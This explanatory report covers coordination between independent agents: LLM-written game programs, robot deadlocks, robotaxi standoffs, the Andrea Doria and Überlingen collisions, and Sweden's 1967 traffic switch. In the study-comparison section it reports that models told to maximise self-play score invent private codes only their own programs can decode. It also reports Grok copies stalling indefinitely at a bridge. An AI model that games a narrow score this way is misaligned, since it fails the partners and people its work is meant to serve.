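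The definition helped less when models wrote programs. In the cat-and-dog game, the average score between programs from different models rose from -0.51 to 4.46. The gains were small in most other games because the programs often did not handle unusual situations. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the definition over many rounds, keeping the versions that worked best in the cat-and-dog and bridge games. The final version was a single sentence, about a third as long as the handwritten definition, that favours actions which make sense under several readings of the situation. It worked better than the handwritten definition for Grok 4.1 Fast, with modest gains for other models.

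### Programs that improve with practice

A few weeks later, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reported very different results. Newer models had up to two hours to write a program, test it in a simulator and revise it. Each model did this six times, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions. Each finished program then played without further help from the model.

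The instructions required a program that would work with independently produced partners, but the model could test its program only by pairing it with itself. It had to predict which version would do best with those partners, even if another version scored higher in self-play.

The main test was Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook together. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Typically only one agent can see which recipe to make, and the layouts differ in how the other can find out. In two layouts, the informed agent can demonstrate the recipe by putting the first ingredient in a shared pot. In two more, an agent can give up 5 points to press a button that displays the recipe. In the last two, the agents have to work out a code during the game by watching whether their deliveries succeed.

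On the simpler demonstration layout, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 in self-play and 196 when paired with programs from other sessions. Other-play scored 149 in self-play and 47 in cross-play. The next table gives cross-play scores for all six layouts.

| Layout | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
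| Recipe button, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Recipe button, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Code formed in play, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Code formed in play, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Programs by these two models also worked well with each other, so the result does not depend on a quirk of one company's model. Weaker models scored lower, and even strong models sometimes did worse across sessions than in self-play. On the last layout, Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play but 120 across sessions.

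On the two layouts where the agents had to form a code during play, the programs succeeded by adapting to their partners. On the simpler layout, one program by Claude Fable 5.1 placed markers on a counter to signal the recipe and watched the pot. If the pot stayed empty for 20 steps, or the partner added the wrong ingredient, the program could switch to another pattern of markers, up to four times in a game. While developing a program for this layout, Fable tested its work with invented partners that used different codes or moved at half speed. It recorded that one of these codes remained incompatible.

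Results were similar in Yokai, a card game in which players secretly inspect cards and move them until each colour forms a connected group. With nine cards and perfect memory, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 when paired with programs from other sessions, compared with 4.8 for other-play. With imperfect memory, other-play scored close to zero and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in a small earlier sample of 25 games.

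The models might have seen these games during training. Chirra and colleagues checked by asking them to describe the kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts. The Claude models they questioned named all six, but no model could reproduce a layout exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens. Memory of the published layouts cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's results in one of these, where it scored 81 in self-play and 77 across sessions, while standard self-play training scored 80 and 36.

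### Agreement with one another and with people

In Hanabi, the specialised methods still lead when they play with other runs of the same method. Claude Fable 5.1 roughly matches the best of them when paired with bots trained on records of human games. It scores much higher than they do when paired with a bot that follows the first level of the H-Group conventions, a written guide to hints that many players use. The table gives average scores out of 25 for two-player games.

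| Agent | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with the written conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| High-entropy training guided by Fable's programs | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

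Separate runs of high-entropy training converge on a way of playing that people don't use. Fable did far better with the H-Group bot, even before it received the guide. Fable's result is some of the best evidence that training data can supply a tie-breaker. Four models earned between 83% and 89% of the available points when questioned about the H-Group conventions, so some of that knowledge probably ended up in the programs.

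The guide raised Fable's score with the H-Group bot to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with itself. The last row combines the two approaches. A neural network trained in self-play, with a second goal of choosing the same actions as Fable's program. It kept nearly all of the specialised method's score and learned conventions that other players already knew.

### Why the two studies disagree

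| | Hayler and colleagues | Chirra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Mostly from the GPT-5.2 generation | Up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |
| How a program is made | One attempt | Up to two hours of testing and revision |
| Stated goal | Work with independently produced partners | The same, with a clearer warning about self-play scores |
| Tasks | Small games, most built around one difficulty | Longer games with many chances to observe and recover |
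| Main measure | Average score and rate of failure | Average score |

The use of newer models accounts for part of the difference. When Chirra and colleagues allowed only one attempt, as in the earlier study, GPT-6 Astra still beat the best earlier training method in nine of ten tasks. On the simpler demonstration layout, it scored 151 across sessions with one attempt and 191 after revision. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from revision, rising from 88 to 174. Across three models and ten tasks, revised programs beat single attempts in 25 of 30 comparisons.

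The task also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both studies, wrote programs that cooperated well with one another in the kitchen, but it removed the wall in at most 11% of its turns in the cat-and-dog game. It had no chance to practise the cat-and-dog game, but practice might not have helped. A private code scores 10 in self-play there and the safe plan scores 5, so testing a program with itself favours the private code, which is the wrong choice. In the kitchen, a program that watches its partner can do well both in self-play and with strangers.

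Both sets of instructions warned about unfamiliar partners, so the stated goals differ less than the results suggest. But the goal does have a large effect. Chirra and colleagues repeated the kitchen tests and told the models to maximise only their self-play score. More capable models achieved higher self-play scores but showed a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because they were better at inventing codes that only their own program could decode. A developer that rewards agents for working well as a team could therefore make them less compatible with outsiders as its models improve, unless it also asks for compatibility.

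Neither study settles how the newest models would handle a one-time choice. Chirra and colleagues did not test the cat-and-dog game or the tunnel, and Hayler and colleagues did not let models revise their programs through repeated trials. All the programs in the kitchen also used the same simulator interface, with the same names for actions and positions, but robots from different makers may not share an interface.

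Most importantly, neither study tested physical collisions. One of GPT-6 Astra's kitchen programs does contain rules for agents that get in each other's way. An agent with a finished dish has priority over one with a raw ingredient, which has priority over one with an empty plate. If they have equal priority, the agent from one fixed starting seat gives way. If the conflict lasts more than three steps, the program yields regardless of priority, for a partly random time. The agents can work through the ranking, the fixed label and the random delay because a blocked path only wastes time. The same is true in the tunnel, and on the bridge both agents get a turn to step back.

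Average scores can also hide rare failures, which matter more on a road than in a kitchen. Six programs per model are too few to find them. Even if all six chose the same side of the corridor, up to 39% of the model's programs could still choose the other side, at 95% confidence. To show that programs by one model agree often enough to pass at speed, a developer would need about 130 separately written programs that all chose the same side. Programs from a second company's model would need a separate test.

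## Whether stopping is a safe way out

Two agents that stop when they meet may end up in deadlock, because one of them has to move first. Developers would still need far fewer tests if their agents never passed each other at speed. In the corridor game, two agents that always slow never collide, and each receives 0.5, but this payoff assumes that slow agents can still get past each other.

### The price of waiting

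Suppose "slow" now means "stop", and the agents lose 0.1 for every period in which both wait. If one waits while the other picks a side, they pass and receive 0.5, as before. If both wait for n periods before somebody clears the way, they receive 0.5 - 0.1n. This payoff falls to zero after 5 periods and to -4.5 after 50, which is the average payoff when both agents swerve to random sides.

The lost time also changes what each agent should do. In the original game, an agent gained nothing by swerving while its partner slowed. Now it gains by going first, because it avoids the wait. Its partner has the same reason to go first, and they may collide if both go, so the corridor has become a splitting problem.

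Let w be the chance that the partner waits, and L the total loss if both agents wait. An agent that goes, choosing its side at random, receives 0.5 if the partner waits and -4.5 on average if the partner goes too. An agent that waits receives 0.5 if the partner goes and 0.5 - L if the partner also waits. Going is better when

0.5w - 4.5(1 - w) > 0.5 - wL, which simplifies to w > 5/(5 + L)

| Loss if both wait (L) | Periods at 0.1 each | Going is better if the chance that the partner waits is above |
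|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 98% |
| 1 | 10 | 83% |
| 5 | 50 | 50% |
| 20 | 200 | 20% |

An agent should go only when it is almost certain that its partner will stay put if the wait will be short, but if the wait will be very long, going is worthwhile even when the partner will probably go too. A long standoff gives agents a reason to risk both going at once, which is what they stopped to avoid. Agents that never take that risk can wait indefinitely, as some copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did at the bridge when their instructions ruled out arbitrary roles.

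### Robots that see no way forward

A robot may stop even when people would have let it through. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies this "freezing robot" problem in crowds. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty has little to do with why robots freeze. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's exact path, unless it also models how people and robots cooperate to avoid each other. Uncertainty can still contribute, because the further ahead a robot predicts, the larger the area in which each pedestrian might be, and together these areas can cover the whole corridor.

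Suppose three people walk side by side towards a robot and fill the corridor. If the robot assumes that they will keep walking straight ahead, it finds no gap and stops. But people usually make room for someone coming towards them. The robot can find a way through only if it predicts how they will respond to its movement.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* tested a planner with such a model of cooperation. At densities near one person per square metre, it performed about as well as people who steered the robot remotely. A leading planner without the model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler reactive planner, a type common in robot tour guides, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

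These results depend on people making room. Two robots with the same model could each count on the other to move aside, and then neither would. Robots therefore need to agree on how much each will move aside.

### Robots that correct at the same time

Two robots can also get into trouble by both doing too much. Many navigation systems use a velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other robot kept its present velocity. The robot picks a velocity outside this set. van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, showed why two robots that both do this can swing from side to side. For example:

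1. Two robots approach head-on. Each calculates that it can avoid the other by drifting to its own right at 0.4 metres per second.
2. Both do so. They now move apart sideways at 0.8 metres per second, twice as fast as necessary.
3. Each robot finds that the other's drift alone would prevent a collision, so it returns to its preferred straight path.
4. They are back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

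The robots in this example agree about which side to take. Van den Berg and colleagues distinguish their problem from "reciprocal dances", in which the agents disagree about the side, as in the pavement tango.

In their remedy, the reciprocal velocity obstacle, each robot makes half the correction. It chooses the average of its current velocity and a velocity that would be safe if the other robot kept its current velocity. In the example, each robot drifts at 0.2 metres per second, and the two drifts together are just enough to avoid a collision. Neither robot returns to its straight path, because the other's drift alone would not prevent a collision.

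Van den Berg and colleagues proved that this method prevents both collisions and oscillations between two robots, provided they pass on the same side. They do so if each makes the smallest correction that works. Suppose B is slightly to the left of A's path. A is also slightly to the left of B's path, so the smallest correction for each robot is to its own right. In simulations, hundreds of agents used the method to move through crowded spaces without exchanging messages.

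If the robots meet exactly head-on, however, the smallest corrections to the left and right are equal, so the tie remains. Sensor errors can also mislead them when they are almost head-on. If A detects B slightly to its left while B detects A slightly to its right, A moves to its own right and B to its own left. They move towards the same wall and still block each other.

The robots also have to agree on how to share the correction. Van den Berg and colleagues allow unequal shares, so a robot with priority might make 30% of the correction and the other 70%. But if each robot believes it has priority, together they make only 60% of the correction and may still collide. Equal shares are therefore also a fixed rule, though one that applies to every encounter.

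### Why symmetric robots come to a halt

Robots can stop permanently even when their safety software works as its designers intended. Grover, Liu and Sycara, in *Why Does Symmetry Cause Deadlocks?*, studied robots with control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach another. Each robot repeats these steps:

1. A simple controller proposes a velocity straight towards the goal. The further away the goal is, the higher the speed.
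2. A safety filter checks whether this velocity would bring the robot towards another one too fast.
3. If so, the filter replaces it with the permitted velocity that is closest to the proposal.

For two robots, the paper's safety condition gives each of them a maximum speed towards the other:

maximum approach speed = γ(D² - S²)/(4D)

D is the distance between the robots, S is the minimum safe distance, and γ controls how late they may brake. With S = 1 metre and γ = 1 per second, the limit is 0.375 metres per second when the robots are 2 metres apart, 0.21 at 1.5 metres, 0.05 at 1.1 metres and zero at 1 metre.

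Suppose two robots face each other and each has its goal behind the other. Each robot's proposed velocity then points straight at the other robot, and the closest permitted velocity points the same way but is slower. Moving sideways would be safe, but the filter never adds sideways movement because that would take the velocity further from the proposal. The robots therefore brake along the same line until they stop at the minimum safe distance.

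Grover and colleagues proved that this always happens to two robots in this position, even if one is faster or has further to go. Such differences affect which robot brakes first, but not the direction in which either moves. Small differences between agents therefore don't always settle a tie without a rule. To settle this one, a difference would have to move one robot sideways or make one go first, and a difference in speed alone does neither here.

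Three robots can get stuck in the same way. The researchers placed identical robots at the corners of an equilateral triangle and gave each a goal on the opposite side of the centre. All three approached the centre at the same speed and stopped before reaching it. In simulations, deadlocks also occurred with more robots and in less symmetric arrangements.

*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) describes deadlock as a balance of forces in which the controller pulls each robot towards its goal and the safety constraints push it back equally hard. The paper proves that deadlocks lie on the boundary of the safe region, so the guarantee against collisions still holds, but the robots never reach their goals.

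### Bias, noise and priority

Designers can fix the two-robot case by adding the missing sideways movement. If every robot turns its proposed velocity a few degrees to its own right, two robots that meet head-on pass each other. This builds "keep right" into the controller, so it works only if all manufacturers choose the same side.

A small random push, or perturbation, does not require the robots to share a preference for one side. But two independent pushes send the robots towards the same wall half the time, so they may have to try again, as agents do when they choose again at random. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) concludes that noise can prevent some deadlocks but is not guaranteed to work. It recommends letting the robots reach deadlock, detecting it, and then using a separate controller to get them out.

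At a doorway, the robots also need a way to decide who goes first. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) calculates how different their speeds must be. Suppose two robots are each at distance d from the point where their paths cross. The first has to travel d plus its own length before the second has travelled d. If neither robot is longer than d, the first can clear the point in time by moving twice as fast as the second.

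This solution still requires the robots to take different roles. If each slows to half speed to let the other go first, they arrive together.

### Recent work on doorways and narrow passages

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 try to detect a deadlock early and resolve it. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) checks before every movement whether two robots are heading for the same point. It measures the angle between the line that joins them and the direction of their relative motion. An angle near zero means they are approaching almost symmetrically. If the angle is below 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), the system treats this as a potential deadlock and adjusts the robots' speeds.

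*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) uses three warning signs:

- Nearby robots slow down together without getting closer to their goals.
- A robot takes too long to reach the next point on its route.
- Two robots are about to come too close to each other.

Any of these triggers a joint planner, which works out the order in which nearby robots should move. Once they are clear, the robots return to making their own decisions. *PC2P* (2026) takes a similar approach. It identifies the group of robots in deadlock, draws a local map and guides the group until its members can continue. *PC2P* criticises earlier systems for using random moves or replanning for one robot at a time, because robots in a confined space often have to move in a coordinated order.

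A joint planner requires every robot involved to follow its instructions, which is easier to arrange within one company's fleet.

*Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno, 2025) describes a method that avoids this requirement. Each robot can observe the others' positions, speeds and sizes, but not their goals or plans. The method uses the winding number, which measures how far and in which direction the line between two robots turns as they pass. The line makes half a turn anticlockwise if both robots keep to their own right, and clockwise if both keep left. Both robots measure the same direction of turn, so they don't have to translate between one robot's left and the other's.

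The robots use reinforcement learning to learn which way to turn, and a separate controller works out the movements. In simulations and tests with real robots, the method outperformed the alternatives, especially in crowded and symmetric situations. But the winding number only describes the two ways to pass, so robots that learned in separate training runs could still prefer opposite directions, as the self-play agents in the corridor do.

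*FASTFUNNELS* (November 2026) attributes the slow progress of many multi-robot systems in narrow spaces to deadlocks that arise when robots try to stay safe. It notes that methods from game theory can calculate the best joint movement, but that they are too slow for many situations and require each robot to know the others' objectives. Robots from competing companies may not have this information.

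### Standoffs between driverless cars

Driverless taxis have blocked one another on public roads, though published evidence rarely shows why. On 6 December 2025, three Waymo cars came to a standstill on a dead-end street in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo confirmed that two of its cars made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn and said that the cars were unoccupied.

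KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a third Waymo that approached from the other direction and apparently stopped when it detected the other two. The bystander who filmed the scene said the cars kept residents from leaving. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes a later bystander video in which a worker opened the driver's door of the car blocking the street. The car then reversed by itself, and another could drive away uphill.

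Waymo said it was looking into the contact, but the software cause is not public. The two cars had the same software and might have moved into the same space at the same time, as copies often do in splitting problems, or one might have misjudged a distance. The contact shows that cars can collide even at low speed, although the low speed made this collision minor.

An earlier video looks more like a narrow-gap problem. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a clip from November 2024 in which two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van. A third, coming the other way, had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van, and a fourth was stuck behind the third. Banafa, the article's AI expert, suggested that cars that each try to stay safe independently can confuse one another in tight spots. This is plausible, but Banafa was not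 reporting on an examination of the software.

In October 2026, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab blocked one another on a street in Austin, Texas. Herger (2026) published a bystander's video of it in *First Robotaxi Triell*. ifeng's *无人驾驶名场面* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. According to the report, the person who filmed the video said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed to make room. After several attempts, they still had not cleared the way.

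Neither article quotes a statement from any of the three companies, and the software causes are not public. ifeng blames the fact that cars from different companies have no way to negotiate priority. That explanation fits the scene, but the account does not describe a simple tie in which every car waits. If the Cybercab did reverse, one car was already giving way, and the problem may have been a lack of space or the position of the third car.

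A separate standoff in Austin probably began with a driving error. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that a Cybercab passenger photographed one Waymo stopped directly in front of the Cybercab and another behind it. The passenger said that the first Waymo had turned into the wrong lane. A better tie-breaking rule might help the cars get out of such a deadlock, but it would not prevent the driving error.

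### When many vehicles stop

A car that is unsure what to do can stop and ask a person for help, which settles the tie if someone responds quickly. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and many cars needed help at the same time. Fortune reports that some Waymos stopped before junctions and others in the middle of them. One resident counted five at a single junction. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

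Waymo told Fortune that its cars treat broken traffic lights as four-way stops, but that the scale of the power cut created unusual conditions. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, thought the main failure was one of management, because the company could not help so many cars at once. He also asked what would happen if thousands of robotaxis blocked the roads after an earthquake.

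How long a stopped vehicle waits therefore depends on how many others have stopped. Suppose a company has ten remote helpers who each need two minutes per car. A single stopped car waits two minutes, but if 300 stop together, the last one waits an hour. The company could not reliably predict such a wait from its usual experience. Remote help also varies between companies. Senator Markey (2026) wrote to the US road-safety regulator that their policies, standards and qualifications for remote operators differ widely.

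Stopping can also cause problems for people outside the cars. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that Waymo and emergency officials confirmed that a bystander video showed this. Futurism's *Immovable Object* describes the footage, in which the ambulance reversed and took another route. The Waymo moved out of the way several minutes later.

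A stationary car can endanger people who are not part of its encounter with another vehicle. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services (NHTSA, 2026). The letter describes vehicles that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to signs such as flares and flashing lights. NHTSA rejected the idea that these situations were rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency". The letter names no company, and many of these failures are unrelated to ties between two vehicles.

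The corridor game's payoffs cover only the two agents, so they leave out the other people held up by a standoff. Two empty taxis that block each other lose little by waiting, even if an ambulance is stuck behind them. A developer that counts only the delay to its own cars will therefore let them wait too long.

### Compared with a crash

Even so, a blocked street is usually better than a crash. In the corridor game, the payoff for a crash is -10, which is mild for a collision between cars. If it were -1,000 and the partner were equally likely to wait or go, an agent should go only if waiting would lose more than 500, compared with 5 in the original version. A delay of several minutes on a quiet street is unlikely to be that bad.

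The safety record of driverless cars also supports some patience with their caution. Alvarez cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KTVU that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, partly because they cannot speed. He also thinks their failures attract attention because the cars are new. But Waymo's figure covers all driving, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from stopping when unsure. It also does not include harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late.

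The argument that stopping is a safe way out is strongest for slow vehicles on quiet streets. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash behind it, and a passenger jet cannot stop in the air.

Where two cars can stop safely, stopping makes the other solutions less risky to try, because a failed attempt to settle the tie usually only delays them. With a time limit on waiting, the cars would not need a person to end every standoff. But reversing after the time limit does not settle the tie by itself, because both cars may reverse at the same moment, try again, and face the same tie from further away.

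## What happens when only some follow the rule

An agent that keeps right is safe only if its partner doesn't keep left. The 95% certainty it needs in the corridor game depends on the example's payoffs, but the same calculation works for any payoffs and shows what proportion of agents must follow a rule before one of them can rely on it.

### How many must share the rule

Suppose a partner keeps right with probability p and otherwise goes left. A safe pass at speed pays 1, a collision pays -c, and slowing pays s. Keeping right is better than slowing when

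p - c(1 - p) > s, which rearranges to p > (s + c)/(1 + c)

With s = 0.5 and c = 10, the threshold is 10.5/11, or about 95.5%. It approaches 100% as collisions become more costly.

| Cost of a collision (c) | Partners that must keep right | Left-keeping partners the agent can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 1 in 22 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1 in 202 |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 1 in 2,002 |

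For real cars, c is very large. If passing at speed saves ten seconds and a crash is as bad as losing a year, passing at speed is not worth the risk when even one partner in three million is wrong.

The threshold is also a weak standard of safety, and a regulator would want far fewer crashes than it allows. At 95.5%, an agent that keeps right crashes in one encounter out of 22, and its successful passes only just make up for those crashes.

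The behaviour of the agents that don't follow the rule matters as much as their number. With the corridor payoffs, the share that must keep right is:

| What the other agents do | Share that must follow the rule |
|---|---|
| Always slow | Any share |
| Pick a side at random | 90.9% |
| Keep left | 95.5% |

"Keep right" can therefore spread safely through a population of cautious agents. The first adopters lose nothing as long as everyone else slows down, and they gain whenever they meet each other. But if the other agents already keep left, the first adopters crash in almost every encounter.

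An average over the whole population can hide local danger. Suppose 40 of 1,000 robots keep left. The 96% that keep right are just above the threshold if all the robots mix evenly. But if the 40 work in one warehouse with 60 robots that keep right, each of those 60 meets a left-keeper about 40% of the time. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) found that clustering also matters in simulated traffic, where the effect of automated vehicles on flow depended on both their overall share and which vehicles drove next to each other.

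### Two ships that read one encounter differently

On 25 July 1956, the liners Andrea Doria and Stockholm collided in fog off Nantucket, Massachusetts. *Remembering the Andrea Doria* reports 51 people lost and 1,663 rescued. Under an existing rule, ships meeting head-on should both turn to starboard, but the two crews disagreed about the ships' relative positions.

*SS Andrea Doria*, from the marine engineers' professional institute IMarEST, describes how two ships' crews interpreted their radar differently. The Stockholm's crew believed the Andrea Doria was slightly to port and planned to pass port to port. The Andrea Doria's crew believed the Stockholm was slightly to starboard and planned to pass starboard to starboard. The Stockholm turned right and the Andrea Doria turned left, so each moved into the other's path.

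Two ships on exactly opposite courses each have the other on the same side, so at least one crew was wrong about which side the other ship was on. The trade magazine Professional Mariner favours Captain Richard Cahill's analysis, in which the Stockholm's crew began their turn before they could see the Andrea Doria. Radar error and yaw, the swing of a ship's bow from side to side, had made it appear to port when it was slightly to starboard.

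Very small errors can have this effect. If a ship's bow has swung two degrees to starboard of its course, another ship one degree to starboard of that course appears one degree to port. At a distance of 10 nautical miles, one degree is only about 320 metres. IMarEST adds that radars in 1956 did not show the relative direction of another ship's movement. Officers had to work it out by plotting several positions by hand.

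The head-on rule depends on both crews recognising the same kind of encounter. Both would have turned to starboard if they had treated the meeting as head-on, and neither would have needed to turn right if both had judged that they would pass safely starboard to starboard. The p in the formula is the chance that a partner will apply the rule the same way in this encounter, which can be much lower than the chance that it knows the rule. Language models can face a similar problem with alphabetical order, which can give opposite answers in English and German.

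Experts still disagree about who was to blame. PBS reports that some reject the usual view that the Stockholm made the fatal error, though it also says that ship was initially north of its prescribed lane. The parties settled their lawsuits, so no court made a final ruling. According to US Deadly Events' *Andrea Doria and Stockholm collide in Fog off Nantucket Island, MA*, later rules required certified radar operators and radio contact between approaching ships. Better training makes a radar misreading less likely, and radio contact gives crews a chance to discover one before they turn.

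### Two aircraft with different priorities

A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. They had been approaching each other at the same altitude, and both carried TCAS, a system that coordinates climbs and descents between aircraft. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

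| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew descends | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew descends |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent while the controller is busy at another screen |
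| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The two TCAS units chose opposite directions, but the system works only if both crews follow its advice. The Tupolev's crew had conflicting instructions. When the copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The FAA reports that both crews followed their airlines' training. The Tupolev's operator gave priority to controllers, and the aircraft's flight manual described their instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions. The Boeing's operator gave priority to TCAS. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) attributed this difference to the rules. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes the international regulations, and the national and company rules based on them, as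 "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

Ranking the controller above TCAS and ranking TCAS above the controller were not equally good rules. If both crews had put the controller first, the aircraft might still have collided, because the controller had given an order only to the Tupolev and the Boeing's crew could have followed TCAS down without disobeying anyone. If both crews had put TCAS first, they would have avoided the collision, because its instructions covered both aircraft and were compatible.

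Other failures contributed. BFU lists the controller's late reaction as an immediate cause. The controller was working alone at two screens about ten feet apart, and maintenance had disabled both the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call, but could not get through.

A near miss in Japan had exposed the same weakness 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller even though TCAS then advised a climb, while the crew of a DC-10 followed TCAS advice to descend. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. In both cases, every aircraft had TCAS, but not every crew followed the rule for using it.

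### What regulators and engineers changed

Three months after the Überlingen collision, BFU recommended that ICAO give TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, effective that November, stressing that crews should follow an advisory and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal quotes BFU's warning that following an advisory can mean departing from general right-of-way rules as well as from a controller's instructions. The advisory therefore has to take priority over both for the short time it is active.

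Engineers also made TCAS less dependent on every crew following its advice. At Überlingen, the units kept strengthening their original advice even though both aircraft were descending. Version 7.1, published in June 2008, lets the units reverse their advice in more of these cases. A reversal could have sent the Boeing up while the Tupolev continued down. The Tupolev's crew would still have broken the rule, but a collision would have been less likely.

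The same version replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old wording was meant to make pilots climb or descend more slowly, but they sometimes misunderstood it and manoeuvred in the wrong direction.

In 2004 the BFU also recommended sending TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. A controller who can see that a crew has a TCAS advisory to climb is less likely to order that crew to descend.

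### How Sweden changed sides in one morning

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, when it had 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* describes the preparations. Voters had rejected the idea in 1955, with 83% in favour of keeping left, but parliament approved it in 1963. Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and cross-border traffic was growing quickly. Accidents involving Swedish vehicles abroad and foreign vehicles in Sweden were increasing faster than the traffic, and officials attributed this to the difference in rules.

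Workers in Sweden replaced or added about 220,000 road signs and revised about 800 traffic signals. They covered many of the new signs until the day of the change. They also painted the new road markings in white while the old yellow ones were still in use, and drivers had to obey the yellow markings until that day and the white ones afterwards. This let Sweden spread most of the work over several years and still have all its drivers switch sides of the road at the same time.

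The campaign also had to reach almost everyone. Mass media could reach about 90% of the population, according to Trivector (2015), a Swedish transport consultancy. But a switch like this could be disastrous if 10% of people didn't know about it. Campaigners visited isolated, old, sick and disabled people at home, and prepared special material for people who were blind, deaf or did not speak Swedish.

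Sweden did not let drivers practise on the right before the country switched sides. In simulator tests, drivers who switched to the right and then back to the left made more mistakes than those who had stayed on the left. A survey of Swedes who had driven abroad gave similar evidence.

Most traffic had to stay off the roads from 1:00 to 6:00 in the morning. At 4:50, the vehicles still on the road stopped, moved to the right-hand side and waited until 5:00 to set off again. Speed limits were lower than before, and nearly 150,000 volunteers helped pedestrians at busy crossings over the following days.

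These measures mattered because people did not adapt perfectly. The average driver slipped back into a left-hand habit at least once, according to a survey that Baldwin cites. Lower speeds made such a mistake less harmful, which corresponds to a smaller c in the formula. A transport safety expert told Popular Science that drivers may have coped better with other people's errors because they were expecting them.

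### What the accident figures show

Sweden recorded 157 road accidents on the day of the change, far fewer than on a typical day. Baldwin reports that fatal accidents were well below average and total accidents were about average over the first two months. Injuries in accidents with bicycles and mopeds were above average in the first few weeks.

*The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities* (Brüde and Elvik, 2015) reports 1,313 road deaths in both 1965 and 1966, Sweden's highest recorded number. Popular Science gives 1,077 for 1967, a fall of 18%. But Swedes drove on the left for the first eight months of 1967, so the annual figure cannot measure the effect of switching to the right. Brüde and Elvik also found that trends from before 1967 predicted a peak in 1966. Deaths later rose again, though deaths per vehicle continued to fall.

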